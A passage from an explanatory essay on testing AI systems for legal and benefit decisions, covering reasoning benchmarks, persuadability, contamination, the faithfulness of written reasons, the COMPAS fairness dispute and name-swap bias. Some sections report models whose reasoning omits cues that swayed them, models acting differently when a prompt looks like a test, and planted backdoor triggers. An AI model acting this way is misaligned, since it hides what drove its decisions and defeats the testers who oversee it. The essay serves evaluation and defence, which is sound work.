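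Some changes to a case should never affect the outcome, such as replacing a witness's name or putting the other side's argument first. Tests that make these changes don't require lawyers to agree on the outcome, just like the test that adds a ground of justification to a tort case. But a model that refused every claim would pass them.

### Puzzles with a known answer

Another way to control the wording is to have a program write the text. In *Parameterized Argumentation-based Reasoning Tasks for Benchmarking Generative Language Models*, Steging, Renooij and Verheij (2025) used a program to generate puzzles about witnesses who accuse each other of lying. Each puzzle includes the rule that a witness should be believed unless someone testifies that the witness is lying. If Alice says the train is late and Bob says she is lying, the answer is no. If Charlie then says Bob is lying, Alice becomes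 believable again. In a single chain, the answer is therefore yes for an odd number of witnesses and no for an even number. The program drew on 474 names and 90 statements, so it could produce puzzles that no model had seen.

The researchers tested seven models on chains of up to 25 witnesses. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 77% of 2,500 puzzles, GPT-4o 72% and GPT-4o-mini 54%. Always answering yes would have scored 52%. GPT-4o could handle two witnesses but did poorly on every even number from four up. OpenAI's o1-preview, built to reason at length before it answers, solved all 75 puzzles it received.

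In a harder version, several chains of witnesses attacked Alice's testimony at once. The right answer was yes in only 225 of these 2,540 puzzles, so a program that always answered no would have scored 91%. No model that took the whole test scored that high. The researchers tested o1-preview only on 262 puzzles that GPT-4o or Claude 3.5 Sonnet had failed, and it got 22 of them wrong.

Shuffling the testimony revealed one likely cause of the errors. The published scores imply that GPT-4o answered yes to about 1,425 of the puzzles when Alice's statement came first, but to only about 742 when the statements came in random order. (The table for the unshuffled puzzles has its precision and recall columns swapped, but the other scores show which column is which.) Steging and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o tended to accept the first statement it read. The order doesn't affect the correct answer,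 so a tester could have found this fault without looking inside the model or solving any of the puzzles.

Models also gave different answers to puzzles that differed only in their names and statements. The names may have affected the answers, or the models may have answered the same text differently on different runs. The experiment doesn't separate these causes.

Witness puzzles contain very little law. *Thinking Longer, Not Always Smarter* (Zhang, Grabmair and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models compare a case with a precedent in American trade-secret law. Suppose a company lost an earlier case because it had revealed its secret at a conference. A new claimant who never revealed its secret in public can point to that difference. The defendant can play down the difference if the new claimant gave the secret away in another way, such as during negotiations. A difference is significant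 if one side can emphasise it and the other cannot play it down.

The models received each case as a list of four factors, along with a diagram showing which legal concerns each factor supports. A conventional program worked out the correct answers. There were three tasks, each with 253 test items:

| Task | Five reasoning models | Qwen3 without reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| List the differences that weaken the precedent | 100% | 100% |
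| Decide whether one given difference can be emphasised and whether it can be played down | 65–92% | 30% |
| List all the significant differences | 11–34% | 0% |

In the last task, a list with one mistake counts as wrong, but this doesn't fully explain the low scores. GPT-5 judged a single difference correctly 92% of the time, and two cases with four factors each can differ in at most eight ways. If its errors were independent, it would get all eight right about 51% of the time (0.92⁸), yet no model exceeded 34%. The cases in the last task may have been harder, or the models may have lost track when they had to find and judge the differences together.

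These models were given the relevant facts and still combined them wrongly. In a real court file, they would first have to find those facts. A test on prose alone can't show whether a model missed the facts or combined them wrongly, so a tester should submit the same case both as prose and as a list of facts.

### Hearing both sides

A court hears arguments from both parties, and the argument a litigant can afford may affect the result. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (Suttle and Lillis, 2026) examines this using 15 real appeals on which the judges disagreed, five each from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland. Four language models acted as advocates, writing arguments for each side. Twenty other model set-ups, some of which were the same model with different amounts of reasoning, acted as judges. Each judge received the facts, the legal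 question and one argument for each side, written by different advocates.

Each advocate argued for both sides across the trials, so a judge that ignored the quality of the arguments should have let each one win about half the time. Suttle and Lillis measure the departure from this as

p = |m₁ − m₂| ÷ 2n

where m₁ and m₂ are the two advocates' wins in n trials. The result is 0 if they win equally often and 0.5 if one always wins. For the pair of advocates with the largest gap, the stronger one won between 63% and just over 90% of the time, depending on the judge. With GPT-5.1 as judge, at its medium reasoning setting, the figure was about 72%.

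Being persuadable isn't a fault in itself, because a judge who cannot be persuaded denies the parties a hearing. Suttle and Lillis do not claim to know how persuadable a model should be. A low score does not necessarily show independent judgment. GPT-5 nano, a small model, had the lowest average persuadability when it ran with minimal reasoning, but 58% of its results changed when the researchers swapped the order of the parties and their arguments, compared with about 50% if it had tossed a coin.

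The order of the arguments is legally irrelevant, so in this second test swapping it should not change the result. It changed 11% of results for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 17% for GPT-5.1 at medium reasoning and 18% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 with its larger reasoning budget. Some of these results would have changed even without the swap. When given no arguments, Gemini 3.1 Pro gave its usual answer 92% of the time at its larger reasoning budget, so two runs on the same text could disagree in up to 2 × 0.92 × 0.08, or about 15%, of cases. Its 11% may therefore be ordinary variation. Claude gave its usual answer 97% of the time, which allows for at most 6% disagreement, so the order probably did affect its results. Running each pair of arguments twice in the same order would have been a better control.

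In another test, each model first decided a case without arguments and then received an argument for the opposite result. Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed its answer in 11% of trials when the conversation left out its first answer, and in 55% when the conversation included it. The second setup is much like a judge arguing with a drafting tool about its draft, so the judge should not treat the tool's agreement as a second opinion.

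Suttle and Lillis did not run the experiment on human judges, so it is unknown whether human judges would do better. Two law graduates who compared the advocates' arguments agreed on which was more persuasive in only 100 of 180 pairs.

### Cases the model has already seen

Contamination means that test material was in the model's training data. A contaminated model can pass a dedicated test by recalling the answers, and would then fail on a new claimant. Kordjamshidi, Aslan and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoners or Translators?*, looked for this in SARA, a public set of 376 tax cases. They used a quiz in which a model has to pick out the original text of a case:

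1. The model first sees four reworded versions and the option "none of the above". This reveals which positions in the list it rarely chooses.
2. The researchers put the original text in one of those positions and ask again.
3. They correct the result for chance with κ = (pₒ − pₑ) ÷ (1 − pₑ), where pₒ is how often the model picks the original and pₑ is how often it picked that position before.

Gemini 3 Pro scored 90% to 92%, and GPT-4o scored 25% to 29%. These scores are only suggestive, because a language model did the rewording and a newer model may be better at detecting machine-altered text.

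For a more direct test, Kordjamshidi and colleagues altered figures in the cases, the statutes supplied with them, or both, and recalculated the correct tax. A model that applies the rules it is given should do about as well as it did on the original problems. The table gives the percentage of tax amounts that were exactly correct. In the last two columns, the model only translated the facts into Prolog, a logic programming language, and a program of hand-written rules calculated the tax.

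| Model | Quiz score | Original | New rules | New rules and facts | Prolog, original | Prolog, new rules and facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 90–92% | 81 | 75 | 73 | 88 | 81 |
| GPT-5.2 | 67–73% | 73 | 68 | 62 | 88 | 85 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 56–61% | 70 | 66 | 54 | 83 | 84 |
| GPT-5.1 | 47–57% | 82 | 77 | 66 | 83 | 77 |

All four models did worse on the altered problems when they worked alone. Their scores fell more on yes-or-no questions that involved calculation, where Gemini 3 Pro went from 99% to 75%. Those results are harder to interpret because the wrong amounts in the altered cases differed from the right ones by only about 1% to 5%.

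Memory probably explains part of the fall, but it can't explain all of it. Gemini 3 Pro had by far the highest quiz score, yet its exact answers fell by only 8 points, half as much as those of GPT-5.1. Whatever the cause, an agency should worry about the result, because benefit thresholds change often and a model trained on ten years of guidance may apply an old one. To check for this with the hospital-visit benefit, a tester could raise the capital limit in the supplied rules from £3,000 to £4,000 and submit a claimant with £3,500.

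Rewording the cases made little difference to the scores. On questions without calculation, GPT-5 scored 90% before and after, and Gemini 3 Pro went from 92% to 89%. This is encouraging for anyone who has to rewrite a claim to test a condition, although SARA's cases are much tidier than a court file.

The Prolog results support having the model read the facts and a readable program apply the law. People can then inspect the rules directly, and only have to check the model's rationale for its reading of the facts. But someone has to write the rules, and this approach was less accurate on questions that didn't involve calculation, where Gemini 3 Pro scored 80% with Prolog and 92% without it.

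Contamination is harder to avoid with real judgments. Raina and colleagues tested GPT-5.4 on freedom-of-expression cases and chose judgments published from April 2025 onwards because models had memorised older ones. They acknowledge that GPT-5.4's training data runs to the end of August 2025, so the model could have seen roughly half of the chosen judgments. An agency can avoid the problem by writing its own cases and never publishing them.

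### Grading the written reasons

Reading the model's reasons seems a quicker way to learn its rationale than testing it on hundreds of altered cases, but someone first has to judge whether the reasons are any good.

The European Court of Human Rights asks four questions in a freedom-of-expression case: whether the state interfered with expression, whether the law allowed it, whether the aim was legitimate, and whether the interference was necessary in a democratic society. GPT-5.4 usually covered all four even when the prompt did not list them, though it skipped lawfulness in about 10% of those assessments. It was weaker on substance. In *Tergek v Türkiye*, about printouts and photocopies sent to a prisoner, the court accepted that staff could not reasonably check large quantities of paper for hidden messages, a practical point the model missed. Another weakness was that one of its assessments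 strongly suggested the interference was unlawful, which would have settled the case, but moved on to the remaining questions without a firm conclusion on lawfulness.

How thorough the reasons were also had almost no relation to whether the prediction was correct. Across 60 graded assessments, those with a correct prediction averaged 4.27 out of 5 for thoroughness and those with a wrong one averaged 4.20, a correlation of 0.08. Only five of the 22 cases had ended without a violation, so there were few chances to distinguish a model that understood the law from one that usually predicted a violation. Still, these results don't support the idea that an answer is more likely to be right when its explanation is thorough.

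A model can also give a correct answer for faulty reasons. *Investigating the Shortcomings of LLMs in Step-by-Step Legal Reasoning* (Mishra, Pathiraja and colleagues, 2025) presents a list of error types drawn from models' answers to civil procedure questions. Two of these types are correct conclusions from false premises and correct conclusions from incomplete ones, both of which count as successes in an ordinary accuracy score.

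Checking every step by hand is slow, so researchers have tried using language models as graders. Mishra and colleagues' grader, built on GPT-4o, detected between 84% and 91% of the faulty premises that people had found, but it often disagreed with them about the type of error. Raina and colleagues used three newer models to grade thoroughness. The models agreed with each other more than the law students did, but their scores correlated only weakly with the students' average (0.16 to 0.33). This may be partly because the students' scores clustered near the top of the scale and so varied little. Agreement among several machine graders is weak evidence that the reasons are sound, because the graders may all miss the same errors.

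### How current the results are

| Study | Models tested |
|---|---|
| Steging and colleagues | GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, o1-preview, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Flash, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Haiku |
| Zhang and colleagues | GPT-5, gpt-oss-120b, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash, Qwen3-235B with and without reasoning |
| Suttle and Lillis (judges) | Models from six developers, including GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek 3.1 |
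| Kordjamshidi and colleagues | Twelve models, from GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 to GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro |
| Raina and colleagues | GPT-5.4 |

None of these studies tested GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model in autumn 2026. The later studies use newer models but different tasks, so they don't show how much models have improved on the earlier tasks. A current model would probably do much better on the witness puzzles, since o1-preview already solved the simple chains. The tests will still be useful when these scores are out of date, because an agency can run them on the exact model it plans to use.

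### Do the reasons describe what produced the answer?

Even a legally perfect explanation may be unfaithful. Researchers usually test faithfulness by asking a model a question, then asking it again with an irrelevant cue added, such as a remark that a professor favours option A. If the answer switches to A, the cue very probably caused the change. The researchers then check whether the model's reasons mention the cue.

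Turpin, Michael and colleagues used this method in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). In one experiment, they gave GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 a series of worked examples in which the right option was always A. The models then chose A more often on new questions. Cues of this kind lowered accuracy by as much as 36 percentage points. The models' written reasons almost never mentioned the pattern and gave other grounds for choosing A.

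Reasoning models write out a long chain of working before they answer, but this working can leave out something that changed the answer. Anthropic tested this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). When a hint had changed the answer, it appeared in Claude 3.7 Sonnet's working only 25% of the time and in DeepSeek R1's 39% of the time. Both models are now old, but newer ones are not necessarily easier to monitor. In September 2026, OpenAI stated that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra had become harder to monitor.

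These percentages measure how often models disclose a planted hint, not how faithful their written steps are in general, and they don't show that the steps are useless. In Zhang and colleagues' second task, the reasoning version of Qwen3 scored 79% and the version without reasoning scored 30%, so the written steps probably helped produce the answers, although the two versions also had different training. Written steps can contribute to an answer and still omit something else that influenced it.

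A model's working can also show where an error arose. When gpt-oss-120b wrongly called a difference significant, its working showed that it had overlooked a factor in the precedent that supported the same side on the same issue and so allowed the difference to be played down. But longer working is not a sign of better working, since GPT-5 used about 45% more text on the items it got wrong in that task than on those it got right. Zhang and colleagues suggest that models get stuck in unproductive reasoning, though harder items could also cause both the extra length and the errors.

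A court often can't read a model's full reasoning. In Raina and colleagues' simplest set-up, GPT-5.4 produced on average about 1,700 tokens of hidden reasoning and 1,300 tokens of visible output, and a court would receive only the visible output. Suttle and Lillis noticed that a model's visible reasoning occasionally favoured one party before the model named the other as the winner.

The order of the arguments is a natural cue for a legal tester to vary. If swapping them changes the winner, and both drafts mention only the statute and the precedents, neither draft fully describes what produced its result. GPT-4o showed the same pattern in one witness puzzle, where it accepted Alice's statement when it came first and rejected it when it came last, and neither explanation mentioned the order.

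The reasons are therefore best used as suggestions for what to test. Suppose a claimant meets every condition except the £3,000 capital limit, and the model writes that it refused her because her capital was over that limit. The tester lowers her capital to £2,500 and submits the claim again. If the model still refuses, the stated reason was wrong or incomplete. The tester should also change some facts that the reasons leave out, such as the length of the file, because an unfaithful explanation is most likely to mislead by omitting something that affected the decision.

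### The comparison with a judge's written reasons

Zerilli and colleagues object to holding software to a higher standard than judges, and their objection also applies to written reasons. A judge may decide on instinct and then write an opinion that makes the result look inevitable.

The objection holds for a single decision, because a judge can adopt any draft whose steps she has checked. It is much weaker for predicting how the system will decide the next case. A judge who writes that capital of £3,500 defeats a claim is expected to apply the same limit tomorrow, and colleagues and lawyers will object if she doesn't. Writing can also change her decision, because she may find she can't justify the result she first had in mind.

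A language model's reasons can influence its answer if it writes them first, but nothing commits the model to using the same reasons in later cases. Unless someone supplies the earlier decision, the model has no record of it and may use a different reason for the next claimant. Its draft may sound as settled as a judge's opinion, so readers who are used to judges may assume that the model is consistent across cases, even if nobody has tested this.

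Comparing the models with an ideal judge would be unfair, because experienced judges had disagreed on the 15 appeals that Suttle and Lillis used, and human judges might also be affected by which side they hear first. If they are, their opinions probably don't mention it either. But a court can rerun software with the arguments in the opposite order as often as it likes, which it can't do with a judge who remembers the case, so it has little excuse for accepting the software's written reasons without testing them.

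## Checking for unfair treatment from outside

A claimant's race should not affect a benefit decision. An agency can check for unfair treatment from outside in three ways. It can compare the system's error rates between groups, change a protected attribute such as race or sex and rerun the case, or look for facts that stand in for the attribute, such as a postcode. These checks can show that outcomes are unequal using only the system's outputs. Finding out why is harder, and the long dispute over COMPAS, an American tool that scores the risk of reoffending, shows how outsiders can get the reason wrong.

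### What each check finds and misses

The hospital-visit model that requires everyone to be 65 fails one of these checks and passes another. When ages are spread evenly from 0 to 100 and only age is in doubt, it is wrong about just 2.5% of claimants overall. But comparing error rates by sex shows that it refuses 12% of the women who qualify and none of the men who do. Women qualify from ages 60 to 100, and the model refuses those aged 60 to 64, which is five of the 41 ages.

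To make this comparison, the agency must know the correct outcome of each case and each person's group. It may know the correct outcome only for claims that someone has reviewed, and it may never have recorded ethnicity. The comparison also doesn't reveal the cause. The same 12% could come from a wrong age limit or from contribution records that went missing when women changed their surnames.

An attribute swap is a more controlled test. The tester takes one file, changes only the claimant's sex from female to male, and runs it again. The tester doesn't need to know the correct outcome, and if the answer reliably changes, the swap caused it. But the model with the age limit of 65 passes this test because it refuses both a 62-year-old man and a 62-year-old woman, although the statute requires different answers. A swap test assumes that the attribute should make no difference, which is reasonable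 for race or nationality in a benefit rule that mentions neither. Where the law gives an attribute a role, the tester needs a separate test of that role.

Swaps also miss the effect of proxies, which are facts that indicate a trait such as race. If a file doesn't record race, the tester can't swap it, but the claimant's address or school may still indicate it. In the hospital-visit benefit, an address legitimately affects the outcome through the distance to the hospital, so the tester should compare two postcodes that are equally far away. If the answer differs, the postcode has an effect that the rule doesn't allow, although the tester still won't know whether ethnicity, income or something else about the two areas explains it. This test finds only proxies that somebody suspected, and a model can identify a group by combining several facts that look harmless on their own.

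### The COMPAS figures

COMPAS rates defendants from 1 to 10, and the Wisconsin Supreme Court's decision in *Loomis* let judges consult it even though its formula is secret. In 2016 the American news organisation ProPublica obtained the scores of people assessed in Broward County, Florida, in 2013 and 2014. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* describes how its reporters matched the scores to criminal records by name and date of birth. They counted people as reoffending if the police arrested them for a new offence within two years, and they treated every score above 4 as a prediction of reoffending.

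| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| People in the comparison | 3,696 | 2,454 |
| Reoffended (base rate) | 51% | 39% |
| Scored above 4, among those who did not reoffend (false-positive rate) | 45% | 23% |
| Scored 4 or below, among those who reoffended (miss rate) | 28% | 48% |
| Reoffended, among those who scored above 4 (precision) | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica focused on the two error rates. Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to have received a medium or high score, while white defendants who did reoffend were more likely than Black ones to have received a low score.

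Northpointe, the company that developed COMPAS, replied that the score was equally predictive for both groups. It pointed to the precision in the last row, which differs by only four points, so a medium or high score gives a judge about the same information whatever the defendant's race. This standard is called predictive parity. Other critics of ProPublica applied a related standard, calibration, which requires people with the same score to reoffend at the same rate in both groups, at every point on the scale. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, confirmed from the same data that COMPAS approximately met both standards and failed ProPublica's.

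### Why the two standards conflict

Chouldechova also proved that a tool like COMPAS could not have satisfied both sides. The four rates in the table are linked by an equation:

FPR = p ÷ (1 − p) × (1 − PPV) ÷ PPV × (1 − FNR)

If two groups have the same precision (PPV) and the same miss rate (FNR) but different base rates (p), their false-positive rates (FPR) must differ.

For example, a tool might have a precision of 0.6 and a miss rate of 0.35 in each of two groups of 3,000 people.

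- In the first group the base rate is 50%, so 1,500 people reoffend. The tool flags 65% of them, which is 975. Since these are 60% of everyone it flags, it flags 1,625 people in total, and 650 of them do not reoffend. That is 43% of the 1,500 who stay out of trouble.
- In the second group the base rate is 40%, so 1,200 people reoffend and the tool flags 780 of them. It flags 1,300 people in total, including 520 who do not reoffend. That is 29% of the 1,800 who stay out of trouble.

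Nobody has treated the groups differently in this example. The first group contains more people who reoffend, so the tool flags more people in it. At the same precision, flagging more people produces more false alarms. The group also has fewer people who don't reoffend, so a larger share of them are wrongly flagged.

The developer could close the gap by flagging more people in the second group, but at a precision of 0.6, the tool would have to flag 97.5% of that group's reoffenders to bring its false-positive rate to 43%. The tool would then miss 35% of reoffenders in the first group and 2.5% in the second, so the groups would have unequal miss rates instead of unequal false-positive rates. The conflict disappears only if the base rates are equal or the tool produces no false positives.

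The proof doesn't show which standard is right, and that depends partly on what a high score leads to. Chouldechova considers a policy that gives the longest permitted sentence to everyone rated high-risk and the shortest to everyone else. The average difference in sentence between two groups is then the gap between the longest and shortest sentences multiplied by the difference in how often the tool flags each group. With ProPublica's figures and a gap of 12 months, Black defendants who would not have reoffended would serve about two and a half months longer on average than white defendants who would not have reoffended. They have a strong complaint even if the tool is equally precise for both groups. If a high score instead led to a place on a support programme, false alarms would do less harm, and the people with a complaint would be those the tool missed.

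An agency that compares groups should therefore publish the base rate, both error rates and the precision for each group. A supplier that reports only one of these figures may have picked the one on which its product does well.

The equation holds for any data, but the Florida base rates depend on the quality of the records. An arrest is not proof of a crime. If the police arrest one group more readily for the same conduct, that group's base rate and the tool's precision for it will both look too high. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (Barenstein, 2019) also reports an important mistake in the files that ProPublica built to study reoffending within two years.

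### How COMPAS uses age

Unequal error rates do not show that COMPAS uses race or a proxy chosen for it. Rudin, Wang and Coker (2020), in *The Age of Secrecy and Unfairness in Recidivism Prediction*, demonstrate this with a rule that uses only age, predicting a new arrest only for people aged 24 or under. According to an earlier version of the paper (2018), the rule's false-positive rate is about 10 points higher for Black defendants than for white ones, and its miss rate is about 10 points higher for white defendants. Black defendants in the Florida data were younger, with a median age of 27 against 33. People can still disagree about whether the rule is fair, even though it is fully transparent.

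ProPublica tried to separate the effect of race from that of other factors with a regression, a statistical method that estimates the effect of one factor while holding the others constant. It adjusted for sex, age, earlier offences, the seriousness of the charge and whether the person later reoffended. Black defendants were still 45% more likely than white defendants to get a medium or high score.

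Rudin and colleagues argue that this inference rested on a wrong assumption about how COMPAS uses age. ProPublica had sorted defendants into three age bands (under 25, 25 to 45, and over 45). To find how the score actually depends on age, Rudin and colleagues started from Northpointe's guide for practitioners, which presents the score as a weighted sum. Only the defendant's current age and age at first arrest can lower that sum. Someone with a first arrest and no other risk factors should therefore have the lowest possible score for their age, so plotting the lowest scores at each age should show what age alone contributes.

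Those points formed a curve, not the straight line they would have formed if the guide was right. Before conversion to the ten-point scale, the general score fell by about 0.056 for each year of age up to 33, by 0.032 a year from there to 50, and by 0.021 a year after that. On these estimates, a 26-year-old scores about 0.74 higher than a 44-year-old with the same record, but ProPublica's regression put both in the same age band. If Black defendants were also younger within that band, the regression would have attributed part of the effect of age to race.

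Rudin and colleagues then subtracted the effect of age and tried to predict the rest of the COMPAS score with and without race. Adding race reduced the prediction error by 1.5% to 3%. They concluded that COMPAS depends on race at most weakly after accounting for age and criminal history.

That conclusion may be too reassuring. If race added a fixed amount to one group's general score, an amount of about 0.2 would produce error reductions of the size they found. A defendant under 33 would have to be three or four years younger for their score to rise as much. The amount might not come from race itself, because the researchers had none of the 22 questionnaire answers about work, education and drug use, which they expected to be correlated with race. One of these answers is about how hard the defendant finds it to get a job above the minimum wage. So the data can't show whether COMPAS would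 give different scores to two people of different races with the same answers, or whether differences in their answers produce the gap.

The reconstruction also needed correcting. *Broader Issues Surrounding Model Transparency in Criminal Justice Risk Scoring* (Rudin, Wang and Coker, 2020) responds to Northpointe's objections. Northpointe had called the guide's equation an informal description that left out how the company transforms the variables, which fits the curve the researchers found. It also pointed out that COMPAS counts arrests, whereas the researchers had counted charges. When they switched to arrests, they began to see a clearer link with criminal history than in their original paper, which had found surprisingly little.

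Critics often described COMPAS as a model with 137 inputs. Its developer, now trading as equivant, objected in its *Official Response to Science Advances* that most of these measure a defendant's needs and do not predict reoffending. In their reply, Rudin and colleagues accepted that the violence score uses at most 26 inputs.

Both sides of this dispute were analysing old scores. They could not submit cases of their own, so they had to guess which statistical adjustments would imitate a controlled test. A tester with access to the running system could enter the same invented defendant at every age from 18 to 70 and see directly how age changed the score. Northpointe says that every agency using the tool already has full access to its variables and scoring process, so an agency could presumably have run this test in an afternoon.

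For COMPAS, publishing the formula would have been just as good. The company describes the formula as an ordinary regression on a few transformed variables, which a statistician could read, unlike a neural network's weights.

### Swapping names in a language model

Anyone with access to a language model can swap a name in seconds, but running the test under realistic conditions is harder. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, asked models to decide whether job applicants should get an interview. They gave the models the same CVs under names that suggested a Black or white, male or female candidate. Every prompt also contained one of four warnings against discrimination.

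With a simple prompt, the warnings appeared to work, and interview rates hardly differed between groups. The researchers then added details a real employer would include, such as the company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its careers page. Interview rates then differed by up to 12 percentage points. The gaps consistently favoured Black candidates over white ones and women over men, so a tester who looked only for discrimination against Black or female candidates would have missed them.

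Small changes to the prompt made the bias disappear and return. When GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash had to answer only yes or no, a description of Meta, the owner of Facebook, produced racial gaps of 6 to 9 points. The gaps vanished when the models had to reason before answering. They came back when the prompt also told the models to accept only the top 10% of candidates. (For this last test the researchers used the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet, because Claude 4 Sonnet rejected nearly everyone.)

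Newer models have replaced all of these, and hiring is not adjudication, so the size of the gaps cannot be used to predict what a court's drafting tool would do. The sensitivity to context is more worrying for courts. A supplier may have run its name swaps on short, invented disputes, while the court submits long files with its own templates and instructions. The court should repeat the swaps with its real prompts, and again whenever it edits them. It should also count how many cases change in each direction, because ten changes in favour of one group and ten against it would average out to zero.

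Reading the models' reasons would not have revealed the bias. Karvonen and Marks examined 63 CVs on which Claude 4 Sonnet's decision changed with the candidate's race or gender. The model's written reasoning never mentioned either.

Removing the names doesn't solve the problem. In another experiment, the researchers added one line to anonymous CVs saying that the candidate belonged to the alumni network of a historically Black college (Howard or Morehouse) or a mostly white one (Georgetown or Emory). The models favoured candidates from the historically Black colleges. Legal files contain many similar clues, including writing style, from which other researchers have found that language models can infer demographic traits. To test for this, a court could rewrite a witness statement in a different dialect without changing the facts and see whether the draft ruling changes.

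### Finding the cause

Karvonen and Marks then looked for the cause, first from outside the models. Meta's description of its culture praises diversity, which might have led the models to favour certain candidates. The researchers removed every phrase praising diversity and reran the test. The gaps stayed about the same size, so testing outputs alone was enough to rule out that explanation.

The college experiment was harder to interpret this way because a college can indicate a candidate's race, but also prestige, region and fields of study. Karvonen and Marks had chosen colleges of roughly similar standing in the same two cities, which makes the other explanations less likely but doesn't rule them out. They therefore used a separate set of invented scenarios to find patterns of internal activity associated with race and gender in four models whose weights are public, and neutralised those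 patterns while the models read the CVs. The gaps typically fell below 1 percentage point and always stayed below 2.5, including when the only clue was the college.

This is evidence that the models were responding to the college as a sign of race, because the patterns came from scenarios that had nothing to do with the alumni networks. It is not conclusive, since a pattern associated with race might also carry other information. The change also lowered scores on a standard test of general knowledge by 0.1 to 3.7 percentage points, depending on the model. The researchers could not try it on the commercial models, because it requires access to their internals.

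An agency can stop using a system whose answers change with the claimant's name without knowing the cause, but it needs to know the cause to repair the system. Deleting names from the files would have been the obvious repair for these models, but it would have failed because of the alumni networks.

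## What a passed test proves

Suppose a benefit system passes every check. It applies each condition correctly, and its answers don't change when testers reword a claim or swap a name. What the agency can conclude depends mostly on how many of the possible cases it has run. If it has run them all, it knows every answer the system will give. Otherwise, it has to infer the answers to the cases it hasn't run.

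### When a tester can run every case

The Dutch tort example has ten yes-or-no facts, which make 1,024 possible cases, and a computer can test a network on all of them almost instantly. Steging and colleagues did this for the networks they had trained on 500 cases. Networks with one hidden layer averaged 97.24% accuracy, or about 28 wrong answers, and those with two averaged 98.27%, or about 18.

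On the ordinary test, in which half the cases required payment, the same networks had scored 98.45% and 99.03%. The drop shows that in practically every error, the networks found a duty to pay where there was none. If all the errors on the ordinary test were in the no-payment half, the one-layer networks got 3.1% of that half wrong. The same error rate on the 912 no-payment cases in the full list would give 28 errors, which matches the result there. The two-layer figures match in the same way.

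A complete run reveals every wrong answer the system can give from those ten facts. The agency can print all 28 and correct them by hand. But the agency still doesn't know whether the formula states the law correctly or whether a clerk will enter the right facts.

The number of cases grows quickly with the number of facts:

| What the system receives | Possible cases | Time at a million cases a second |
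|---|---|---|
| Tort law, 10 facts | 1,024 | About a thousandth of a second |
| Article 6 (fair trial), 32 factors | 4.3 billion | 72 minutes |
| Hospital-visit benefit, 12 relevant facts | 52 billion | 15 hours |
| Article 6, each answer worded in one of two ways | 18 quintillion | 585,000 years |
| Hospital-visit benefit with the 52 noise attributes | About 10¹¹⁵ | Never |

Testing a small network on 4.3 billion cases is manageable, and the formula gives the correct answers. A commercial system that takes one second per case would need 136 years. Real text also requires far more than two wordings per answer, so nobody can completely test a system that reads court files.

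Dedicated tests cover only some of the possible cases. The two that Steging and colleagues built for tort law, on unlawfulness and imputability, cover 184 of 1,024 between them, and a full set for all five conditions would cover 450. The other 574 cases fail at least two conditions. Dedicated tests leave them out because, in law, a second failure should never help the person who is suing. But a network might not combine the facts that way. It could reject benefit claimants who are too young and claimants who have too much capital, yet approve someone who fails both conditions. Dedicated tests alone would miss this strange behaviour, but ordinary random tests would probably catch it because they contain many such claimants.

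### What a random sample shows

When a complete run is impossible, the tester can draw cases at random. If a share p of all cases goes wrong, the chance that n random cases all come out right is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean result:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3 ÷ n

If a system passes 5,000 test cases without a failure, the upper bound on its failure rate is about 0.06%, with 95% confidence. If the true rate were higher, a test of this size would produce no failures less than 5% of the time. An agency that decides a million similar claims a year could still make up to about 600 wrong decisions.

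Random testing usually misses rarer errors. If an error occurs in one case in 100,000, the chance that 5,000 random tests all miss it is 0.99999⁵⁰⁰⁰, or about 95%. The tester would need roughly 300,000 random cases to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

A sample with no errors is still much better evidence than a high score. The benefit model that ignores both age and distance can score 99.8% on ordinary cases, which would satisfy most buyers. But it would make about 12 errors in 5,000 cases, and the chance that it would make none is below one in 100,000. An agency that investigates every error instead of setting a pass mark would very probably discover that something was wrong, even if it had never thought about distance.

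To test the system, the agency would first need the correct answer to every test case. If a benefit has fixed conditions, the agency can calculate the answers with a formula. If a lawyer has to decide each case and takes ten minutes, 5,000 cases will take more than 800 hours. The agency also needs a fresh sample after each repair, because a supplier can fix the cases that failed without fixing the underlying fault.

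The bound applies to the average failure rate over all cases, so the rate in a small group could be much higher. If only 50 of the 5,000 cases concern claimants who live abroad, a test with no failures bounds the failure rate for those claimants at about 6%.

A passed test's result also applies only to future cases that resemble the sample. Gillies (2024), in *Deep Learning and Knowledge*, retells an example from the philosopher Leibniz. The Greeks and Romans had always seen day turn to night and back within 24 hours, but the pattern fails on Nova Zembla, in the Arctic. More observations from Athens and Rome would not have revealed this. An agency that samples last year's claims has the same problem if a new law brings in a new kind of claimant.

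### Flaws nobody thought to test for

Random tests find common errors, whether or not anyone expected them, and dedicated tests find rare errors that somebody expected. Both kinds of test can miss an error that is rare and unexpected.

Suppose an agency once closed a local office after a fraud, so that nearly all the old files with that office's code ended in refusal. A model trained on those files might learn to refuse any claim with the code. Years later, a few claimants still have it on their records. The tester checks age, distance and capital using copies of an ordinary file with a different office's code, and the model passes every test. If one claim in 100,000 has the closed office's code, a random sample of claims will probably miss the problem too.

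The agency's best chance of finding the code may come after it starts using the system. If a claimant who meets every condition is refused and complains, an attribution or a counterfactual for her case may point to it. This is a good reason to keep examining refusals after a system has passed its tests, though finding the code this way depends on a complaint and comes too late for the first claimant.

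Someone who controls a model's training can also plant a flaw that appears only in response to a secret trigger, which outside queries are very unlikely to hit. Some language models also behave differently when a prompt looks like a test, and as of 2026 testers have no dependable way to rule this out. A court can reduce this second risk by mixing test cases with real files, in the same format and with the same instructions, so that the tests are harder to distinguish from ordinary work. This does not protect against a planted trigger.

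### Two systems with the same answers

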